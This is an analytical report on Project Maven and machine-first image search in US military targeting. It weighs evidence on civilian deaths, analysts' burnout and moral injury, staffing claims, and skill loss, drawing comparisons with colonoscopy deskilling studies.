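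Al-Rawi's family said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. If the car was the intended target, a detector could have marked it correctly and al-Rawi could still have died, either because nobody saw him or because somebody saw him and approved the strike. If the car was the wrong target, the mistake might have come from the detector, an analyst or another source. The published facts don't show which of these happened.

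A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars and *The Independent* there was "no indication that AI was used" in the targeting, and then that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. CENTCOM has not explained who checked the car, which pictures they used or how long they had. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that analysts remain responsible for validating the software's labels, but that is a general duty and doesn't show what happened that night.

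*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

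If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then wrongly decided that it was hostile. The detection would still count as a hit in a test of the detector's accuracy.

### Did Maven change the number of civilian deaths?

In an article that The Intercept published with Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi argues that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article's main figures come from Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them. The deaths per strike are calculated from the other rows.

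| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike. With so few strikes, the change from one strike in seven to one in five could be due to chance.

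The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore applied to only about nine months of the period before Maven but to all of the period after it. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and says it is nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions when the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

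Maven could have contributed to civilian deaths by making mistakes or by finding more targets. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book by way of The Intercept, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10%. But developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the models may have done better there. Even if Maven made no mistakes and strikes became more precise, civilian deaths could still have risen if the extra targets increased the number of strikes fast enough.

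The military's published evidence doesn't isolate the effect of detection software either. Whitworth said that in an exercise, Maven helped one targeting cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. That claim is about speed, and Whitworth's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about staffing. Palantir told The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its statement didn't compare strikes with and without it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some specialists hope the technology will protect civilians, while others doubt that it can replace professional judgment.

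Neither side has a record for every strike of whether a detector found the target first, who checked it and what they looked at. With such records, the Pentagon could compare civilian harm in strikes with and without the software. It would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share that harm civilians. The targets would also have to be similar, because a detector may find more trucks in open desert than fighters in crowded towns, and strikes on those trucks would be less likely to harm civilians even if a person had found them.

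## What does the work do to analysts' mental health?

Analysts who support air strikes may watch a person for days or weeks, see them die, and then study the footage to confirm what the strike did. They work at a base close to home, often at night, and can't tell their families what they saw. This mainly affects analysts of drone video, because those who count parked aircraft in satellite images rarely see anyone die.

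### War seen from near home

A drone operator and an analyst on the same mission see the same video, and a good camera can make people thousands of miles away seem close. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University. A drone operator spends a day watching a person plant a bomb, go out for milk, and then coach the children at soccer. The operator eventually takes part in a strike on that person.

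Analysts may also see a death many times. The Associated Press (2013) reported that analysts at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia repeatedly went over explosions and bomb damage assessments.

Troops who deploy overseas live among people who share the experience. Wallace and Costello (2017), in *Eye in the sky*, cite an argument that this builds cohesion, which protects against combat stress. Analysts instead drive home in 10 or 15 minutes, going "from combat to cul-de-sac," as NPR's *The warfare may be remote but the trauma is real* (2017) puts it. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) says drone specialists may hide their problems if they think admitting them could affect their jobs, which also makes these specialists hard to survey.

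### Four conditions

Burnout comes from chronic stress at work. Its signs are emotional exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a feeling of achieving little. Psychological distress is broader and includes anxiety, sadness and trouble getting along with others, whatever the cause.

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. Moral injury is lasting distress over something a person did, witnessed or failed to prevent that violates their moral beliefs. It can involve guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal, and doctors don't classify it as a separate mental disorder.

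These conditions overlap, but *Workforce mental health as health security infrastructure*, which is about emergency workers, warns against treating them as interchangeable. An analyst who mistook a family for fighters might have no nightmares and plenty of energy but still feel severe guilt. A questionnaire about fear or tiredness could miss that guilt.

### The Air Force surveys

The main evidence about analysts comes from US Air Force researchers. *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout, Clinical Distress* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people in the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), the network that analyses video and other intelligence from drones and aircraft. It compared intelligence personnel with the network's technicians and with support staff at the same bases. *Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and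 Reconnaissance Wing* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) surveyed a wing that mostly intercepts signals and rarely works with combat imagery.

| Group | People | High exhaustion | High distress | Many PTSD symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGS intelligence personnel, 2011 | 411 | 27% | 16% | 1.6% |
| DCGS technicians, 2011 | 152 | 11% | 8% | 2.9% |
| Support staff at the same bases, 2011 | 200 | 8% | 3% | 2.3% |
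| Signals wing, intelligence personnel, 2013 | 1,223 | 16% | 12% | 1.9% |
| Signals wing, support staff, 2013 | 599 | 10% | 7% | 1.9% |

The percentages are shares of people who scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire, not diagnoses. The 2012 report is also inconsistent in places, giving the rate of high distress among support staff as both 3% and 7%, and the rate of high cynicism among intelligence personnel as both 21% and 27%. But whichever figures are used, DCGS intelligence personnel were more exhausted, distressed and cynical than the people around them. They felt just as effective at their jobs, however, and only about 6% reported a low sense of achievement.

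Only about 30% of the people in the 2011 units responded. If those who didn't were no more exhausted than the support staff, the true rate would be about 13%, not 27%. It could also be higher than 27%, because exhausted people may skip a survey that takes 20 minutes or more. A later Air Force survey of 1,717 active-duty DCGS personnel found high exhaustion in 29% and high distress in 19%, so the 2011 result was probably not a fluke. The rates among reservists were much lower, at 14% for exhaustion and 5% for distress.

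PTSD is harder to judge. Only six of the DCGS intelligence personnel passed the cutoff in 2011, so the true rate among people like them could be from about 0.7% to 3.5%. The definition of PTSD at the time also required a response of intense fear, helplessness or horror, but an analyst who is in no danger may feel guilt instead.

Air Force psychologists working inside intelligence units later found that analysts saw at least as much violence on screen as a sample of special operations troops had reported. Analysts who had seen American troops or civilians die, or the enemy commit atrocities, had more post-traumatic stress. They also had other problems that the standard PTSD questionnaires may miss, so a low PTSD rate doesn't show that the killing left analysts unharmed.

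### Is it the shifts or the killing?

In 2011, DCGS intelligence personnel most often blamed their stress on long hours and too few people, then on management, and then on the strain of combining war with home life. They didn't name combat as a main source. Technicians had the same top two complaints. In the signals wing, 30% of the intelligence personnel who answered the question named leadership and communication, and 26% named workload.

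People don't always know what is wearing them down, so Prince and colleagues also checked which working conditions were associated with exhaustion and distress. The table shows how many times higher the odds of exhaustion and distress were under these conditions, with 95% intervals.

| Condition | Odds of high exhaustion | Odds of high distress |
|---|---|---|
| Evening or night shift, compared with day shift | 2 (1.2–3.5) | 3 (1.6–5.6) |
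| 50 or more hours a week | 2 (1.2–3.2) | 2.4 (1.5–3.8), for distress in work and social roles only |
| Four hours' sleep or less before work | 5.5 (2.2–10.7) | 4.2 (1.8–9.6) |
| Seeing a lot of combat, compared with a little | 3.9 (1.3–6.4) | 3.5 (1.4–8.8), for symptoms such as anxiety only |

Doubling the odds doesn't quite double the risk. If 20% of day workers were exhausted, doubled odds would mean 33% of night workers were.

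On these estimates, seeing a lot of combat had a stronger link with exhaustion than night shifts or long hours did, though a weaker one than lack of sleep. But only 32 people were in the high-combat group, and Prince and colleagues calculated the odds for each condition separately, even though the conditions probably overlap. Midnight in Virginia is morning in Afghanistan, so analysts on the night shift may have seen more of the fighting. Lack of sleep could be a result of distress as well as a cause.

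Intelligence personnel in the signals wing rarely saw combat imagery, and fewer of them were exhausted than in the other wing. This fits the idea that the images do harm, but this comparison is also rough because the two wings may have had different hours and shifts.

Shift work and exposure to killing call for different remedies, so it matters which is to blame. More sleep might help someone who regrets a strike, but it wouldn't settle whether the strike was right. For workload, Prince and colleagues recommended steadier shift rotations, more rest, and filling existing vacancies before taking on more missions. They warned that medical care without such changes would only treat symptoms. For exposure to killing, they recommended tracking how much combat each person had seen, and discussing difficult missions afterwards with leaders and a mental health specialist.

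### Civilians, responsibility and betrayal

In August 2026, Air Force researchers Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) presented *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, a study of about 370 people in drone units. The researchers asked participants how often they had seen 16 kinds of combat event on screen and how much support they got from colleagues and leaders. Moral injury was linked especially strongly to events involving civilians and events for which people felt responsible. Support from leaders mattered mainly for feelings of betrayal.

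These links partly reflect how moral injury was measured. The questionnaire asks about experiences that seemed wrong, and someone who has watched civilians die is likely to report this whether or not it still troubles them. Following participants for several years would show whether the distress lasts. It would also include people who quit, which matters because Colon Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that those with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave.

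The researchers also tested whether support reduces the effect of combat events. Statistically significant results were two to three times as common as chance would predict, but the pattern was inconsistent, and support sometimes seemed to make the effect worse. The 128 tests all used the same people and overlapping questions, so a single quirk in the sample could have produced several of these results.

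### Drone crews are a different group

Researchers have studied analysts less than drone pilots and sensor operators, who control the camera and guide weapons. Findings about these crews may not hold for analysts, who see the same video but don't fire. One survey that Wallace and Costello review found high distress in 20% of armed drone crews and PTSD symptoms in 5%, compared with 11% and 2% of airmen in non-combat jobs. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues repeated the survey and found rates of about 11% and under 2% in drone crews (*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, 2014).

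Studies disagree on whether drone crews have worse mental health than crews who fly in their aircraft. A 2023 review concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). But in medical records from 2003 to 2011, drone pilots and other pilots had statistically equivalent rates of mental health problems after adjustment. Such records may undercount these problems. Wallace and Costello cite evidence that troops are two to four times as likely to report symptoms in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identifies them.

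Tanner Yackley, a former sensor operator, told the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* that the aftermath of missile strikes troubled him less than seeing "what the people were doing to each other". Analysts may watch the same atrocities with no power to stop them. Counselling offered only after strikes would miss the distress this causes.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Wallace and Costello found only American studies to review, although more than 400 Australians had worked on unarmed Heron drones in Afghanistan. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* examines stress among Israeli drone operators, who again are not analysts.

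### Support programs

By 2013 a chaplain and a psychologist were walking the operations floor at Langley. In 2016 the Air Force was placing mental health teams inside remote warfare units, according to *Easing Stress of 'Death TV' for Remotely Located Warriors* (2016). Prince and colleagues had recommended specialists with top-secret clearance for DCGS units. An analyst can describe a classified mission to a therapist only if the therapist has the right clearance.

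It is unclear how much the teams helped. The share of DCGS personnel with high exhaustion was 27% in 2011 and 29% in the later survey, so there is no sign of a large improvement. But the work may have become harder between the surveys, or people may have become more willing to admit to problems. A fair evaluation would compare similar units with and without a team.

In a November 2018 exercise, trainers tested whether DCGS crews could give psychological first aid, meaning immediate help to a distressed colleague, during a mission. The U.S. Air Force reported that most crew members lacked the skills and that the standard procedures suited neither the person in distress nor the mission. The exercise couldn't show whether first aid prevents later illness.

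### What might automated detection change?

Software that searches the uneventful video could ease the complaints analysts make most often, because fewer people would need to watch at night and those who do could work shorter hours. Sleep and shifts had strong links with distress, so the benefit could be large. But commanders could instead use the time saved to cover more places. NGA's analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with Maven, but that figure is not evidence that they worked shorter hours.

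Software could also leave fewer analysts watching the same amount of killing. Suppose three analysts each watch one camera, and each camera records one strike a week. If a detector lets one analyst cover all three cameras, that analyst sees three strikes a week instead of one, with fewer quiet hours between them.

Spending less time on each target might make analysts less attached to the people they watch. They would also know less about those people when deciding whether a detection is right. If an analyst has 36 seconds to check a target and the strike kills a family, the analyst may feel responsible for an error they had no real chance to catch. Kirkpatrick told Campbell that moral injury could come from "nominal responsibility without genuine control".

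In *Moral injury in modern warfare* (2026), a reflection on clinical experience, the psychiatrist Dotan Braun argues that technology and divided responsibility don't create moral injury by themselves but change how people experience responsibility. An analyst who shares a decision with a machine might blame themselves less for a wrong label but feel more betrayed by the leaders who told them to rely on the software. If so, a survey would need separate questions about guilt and betrayal.

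Kirkpatrick calls it an open question whether AI increases moral injury, and wants more research on how particular systems affect their users. The Air Force carried out the 2011 and 2013 surveys before Project Maven began, so they can't show whether it does. In their 2026 study, Colon Rivera and colleagues compared combat events and social support, but didn't compare units with and without detectors.

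A new Pentagon study may not answer this question either, because it isn't required to cover automation. Horsford (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, proposed a study of mental health in drone operations that would include people who analyse combat imagery. Congress then required one in its defence bill for 2026, with a report due in December 2026. Georgia Butcher, an anthropologist who has studied drone personnel, told DefenseScoop that analysts were "long overdue" for inclusion. The study must cover shift work, witnessing killing remotely, isolation, and exposure to civilian casualties, and assess whether support services are adequate.

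The Air Force could measure a detector's effect by giving it to some units a few months before others and surveying both groups. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in high exhaustion from 27% to 20%, it would need about 570 responses from each group, which means surveying 1,900 people per group if 30% respond. Detecting a fall in PTSD from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 responses from each group. The survey should also record how many strikes each analyst saw and how many targets they judged, because a detector could reduce exhaustion while making moral injury more common.

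## What happens to staffing, training and manual skill when machines search first?

When a detector searches first, an imagery analyst spends less time searching images and more time checking what the software marked. In the launcher example, searching all 20,000 tiles by hand at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Checking the 34 alerts at the high threshold takes 17 minutes. An agency can use the time saved to study harder problems or cover more places, or it can employ fewer people.

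### More time for the unfamiliar?

Kalweit, NGA's former director of analysis, wanted analysts to spend the time on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, where they might find the first signs of a surprise attack. According to Lopez, she said this work got less than 10% of analysts' time, while the most familiar work got up to half.

In a 40-hour week, analysts would spend up to 20 hours on the most routine work and under four on unfamiliar problems, the least routine. If software did 30% of those 20 hours of routine work, in line with Markham's estimate for basic analytic work, it would free six hours, enough to raise the time for unfamiliar problems from about four hours to about ten.

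There is no public evidence that analysts have gained this time. NGA's analysts sorted through 40% more imagery, which suggests that at least some of the time saved went into covering more.

Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, gave a more dramatic estimate in an interview quoted by CSIS. He said that before these tools, people spent "like 3 percent" of their time analysing data and the other 97% gathering it. On those figures, cutting gathering from 97% to 94% would double the time for analysis. But Cukor was describing the collection of data from many separate sources, and a shared map can reduce that work even if people still find every object by eye. Both estimates come from officials promoting the technology, and neither seems to rest on a time study.

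Kalweit said analysts welcomed help with dull work such as identifying objects and detecting change. She expected friction if a machine began interpreting an object's presence for them, because they value that part of the job most and think they do it best.

### Twenty people and two thousand

About 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, are said to have matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. The claim goes back at least to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

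The 2,000 people worked in a war, while the 20 worked in one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simple simulations and end with troops firing live rounds at practice targets. A mistaken identification in an exercise doesn't kill civilians, so a team may work faster than it would in combat.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise, but the study doesn't define the "performance" that the 20 people matched. It could mean the number of targets, the time spent on each or the share correctly identified. The figure of 20 also leaves out employees of the at least 21 companies that helped build the system, while the 2,000 may include people who supported the wartime cell from elsewhere.

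Machine detection may also account for only a small part of the labour saved. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk quoted by CSIS that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Combining those systems into one would save labour even without a detector.

Software would have to do 99% of the work to reduce 2,000 people to 20. Markham estimated 30%, and only of basic analysis. The exercise is therefore poor evidence that an imagery unit could manage with a hundredth of its analysts.

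Much of the imagery that detectors search would otherwise go unexamined. In 2022 an executive at Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites. Even at 230 working days a year, keeping up would take nearly 20,000 analysts on duty every day, more than NGA's entire staff.

The amount of imagery is also growing, and Bredenkamp expects NGA's data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Suppose tools now do 30% of the analysis and the work triples with the data. The tools would then have to do about 77% of the analysis for the same number of analysts to keep up, so NGA could adopt much better software and still need all its current analysts.

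### Leaving, hiring and retraining at NGA

NGA nevertheless lost staff in 2025, for reasons that had little to do with detectors. In February it offered employees deferred resignation, which let them leave early but be paid until September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DIA, NGA among growing number of intel agencies offering buyouts* (2025). The offer was part of the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists "workforce adjustments" among the agency's main management challenges.

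The number who left is not public. Defense One, citing the agency's website, puts NGA's current workforce at about 14,500 civilian, military and contract employees, while Markham told Congress in March 2026 that it had over 15,000 professionals. The difference doesn't measure the losses, because both figures date from after the cuts and may count different people. It is also unclear how many of those who left were imagery analysts, or how experienced they were. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Defense Department plan how to share the lessons of its staff reductions since January 2025, and the department agreed.

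By June 2026 NGA was hiring again. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate operations director, said every new employee had to "prove some capability of AI and data management" and then take training in both. Existing staff had to take the training too. Bredenkamp made AI literacy one of her workforce priorities, according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026). None of these announcements mentions a test of whether analysts can still search an image without a detector.

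Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, said there was "a lot of fear" among staff "that their job is going away", according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’*. Muth was speaking about the workforce in general and gave no survey figures, so it is hard to know how common the fear is among imagery analysts. The fear is consistent with Kalweit's account, since an analyst can be glad to stop counting trucks and still worry about being replaced.

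Analysts also help build the software that may replace part of their work. Kalweit said NGA had its most consistent success when developers worked side by side with analysts. Analysts who fear for their jobs may be less willing to help.

### Why verifying might weaken search

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and other plants run largely by automatic control. Designers automated the routine work and left operators to take over when something went wrong. But operators who rarely controlled the plant by hand lost the skill to do so, and they needed it in the most difficult conditions. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, experience their successors would not have. Operators of the most reliable systems might therefore need the most training, because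 they would seldom get to practise.

The argument fits machine-first search well. An analyst would most need to search by hand when the detector fails, for example because an enemy has a new launcher or snow has changed the scene. Imagery analysts are also worse off than plant operators in one respect, because a failing plant usually shows signs of trouble, such as rising pressure, while a detector that misses a launcher may give no sign.

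In the launcher example, a new analyst searching by hand for eight hours sees 960 tiles, of which on average one contains a launcher. A new analyst checking the detector's high-threshold alerts sees 14 launchers and 20 things that resemble launchers in 17 minutes. Checking alerts gives much more practice at telling launchers from sheds and lorries, so it could make analysts better at identification.

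The second analyst sees little ordinary ground. Somebody who has looked at thousands of unremarkable tiles learns where lorries usually park and what a quiet depot looks like, and may notice when something is out of place. The second analyst also sees only the launchers that the detector can find. If it misses launchers under netting, a newcomer may never learn what they look like. Pierson's case for making machine-first search the default would be stronger with a plan for teaching newcomers what the detector doesn't show them.

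In April 2026, Muth said she feared that NGA would "lose a lot of our expertise" by automating functions. The fuller quotation in DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* shows that she was talking about human-resources staff. She feared that automation would remove the tasks through which they learn to "understand HR and the nuances and complexities". CyberScoop's report of the remark could be misread as referring to analysts, because the article also discussed how they would use AI. Defense One's report that an NGA official feared employees' skills would atrophy appears to refer to the same remark. Muth's reasoning is close to Bainbridge's and could apply to analysts, but it is not evidence that analysts have lost any skill.

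### What happened to endoscopists

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Detectors draw boxes around possible growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced a detector in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others.

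Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the detector arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detector (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

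| Endoscopists | Before the detector | With it on | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish rows count colonoscopies with an adenoma or cancer, and the Norwegian rows count those with any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only changes within a row are comparable.

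The Polish study was observational, and other things changed when the centres introduced the detector. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have examined each patient faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on examination times. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but it could not correct for unrecorded differences.

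The rate on days with the detector is another reason for doubt. At 25.3%, it was also lower than before the detector arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could have lowered both rates. The doctors could also have become less careful on all days, with the detector partly making up for their reduced care.

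Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the software. That is more plausible than a loss of ability, since the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and the change took only a few months. They continued to find about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies.

The Norwegian result could mean that any decline disappears once people stop using a detector. Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after taking the detector away, while the Polish doctors were still using theirs on other days. But the Norwegian result is uncertain enough that the experienced endoscopists could have had a lasting fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced ones also had over a year more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

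Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura in which unaided detection held steady over three years, a result that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with a detector later did better on colonoscopy quality measures than those who had learned without one. Their study included only six endoscopists, but it counts against the idea that newcomers must learn less when software helps them.

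In a 2026 review of medical AI, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, the Polish colonoscopy study. No public study appears to measure skill loss in imagery analysts, though an agency may have classified results. The colonoscopy results could understate the risk for analysts. An endoscopist with a detector still looks at the whole bowel, whereas an analyst in a machine-first system never opens most of the images.

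### Keeping analysts able to search

Agencies have several ways to preserve the skill, and each exercises a different part of the job.

| Response | What analysts practise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided search | Searching, and knowing ordinary scenes | Real targets are too rare for much practice at finding them |
| Seeded test images | Finding known targets | It may not help with new types |
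| Instruction in detector errors | Deciding when to doubt the software | The errors change with each new model |
| Certification of users | Rules and correct use of the tools | A certificate doesn't keep a skill in practice |

Suppose each analyst spends one hour of a 40-hour week (2.5%) searching tiles the detector left unmarked, which also contributes to the audit of missed targets. At about 120 tiles an hour, and with one launcher in about 3,300 unmarked tiles, the analyst would come across a launcher roughly twice a year. The searches would keep the analyst familiar with ordinary ground but give little practice at finding launchers.

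Hidden test targets, like the fake weapons that airports insert into baggage X-rays, would supply that practice. They would also let an agency measure skill loss. The agency would need about 290 hidden targets in each round to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of targets found. With one target in every ten images and 30 seconds an image, a round would take about 24 hours of searching, or little more than an hour each for 20 analysts. The agency could tell whether the detector caused any fall by comparing these analysts with a group that kept searching by hand. The Polish study could not make that distinction.

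Bainbridge recommended regular manual work and practice on simulators, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Seeded images have the same limit, because the agency has to know what a new launcher looks like before it can seed an image of one.

Teaching analysts how a detector fails would help them decide when to search for themselves. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. To notice this, they had to know roughly what the software should have been finding. But in the experiment with camouflaged soldiers, explaining an aid's mistakes made students rely on it even when they should not have. Lessons should therefore include cases in which the detector is wrong but reports high confidence.

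NGA has a programme called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT, to train and certify everyone who writes or uses its geospatial AI. NGA describes the programme's purpose as ethical and responsible use, which is different from maintaining analysts' ability to search imagery without AI. It has not published results showing whether certified users make fewer errors. A separate pilot accredits the models themselves, but an accredited model can still miss a launcher, and a certified user may not notice the miss.

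### Half an hour of training

One experiment suggests that even a short class can improve analysts' judgment, although it did not test overhead imagery. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested how well 32 US intelligence analysts could tell AI-generated images of people from real photographs. The analysts judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class and judged 40 more. About half the images they judged were AI-generated. The class covered seven real photographs and 50 AI-generated images with flaws such as malformed hands and impossible shadows. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 72% to about 82%, a gain of nine percentage points before rounding.

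The real gain was probably smaller. The images came in two sets, and each half of the group saw the two sets in a different order. These figures follow from the published statistical model.

| Order of the images | Before the class | After the class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% | +1 point |
| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% | +10 points |

The reported nine points is the difference between the two changes. A difference like this would appear even if the class taught nothing, as long as set A was easier than set B. Averaging the two changes cancels out the difference in difficulty between the sets and gives a gain of five or six points, from 70% to about 75%. Kamali and colleagues also averaged d' over both orders, and it rose by a statistically significant 0.36, so the analysts did improve.

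They also report that most of the improvement was on real photographs, but the same averaging gives an improvement of about three points on real photographs and eight on AI-generated ones.

Every analyst took the class, so practice on the first 40 images may explain some of the gain. The second test came immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted. The analysts worked without a detector and judged whole photographs rather than searching them. The experiment therefore can't show whether training preserves the ability to find a launcher in a satellite image after months of checking alerts.

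Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that may be useful to people designing lessons on detector errors. In it, a written checklist of visual clues, with no example pictures or feedback, brought no significant improvement. A class on a launcher detector would probably work better if it showed analysts dozens of the detector's actual mistakes instead of listing its weaknesses.
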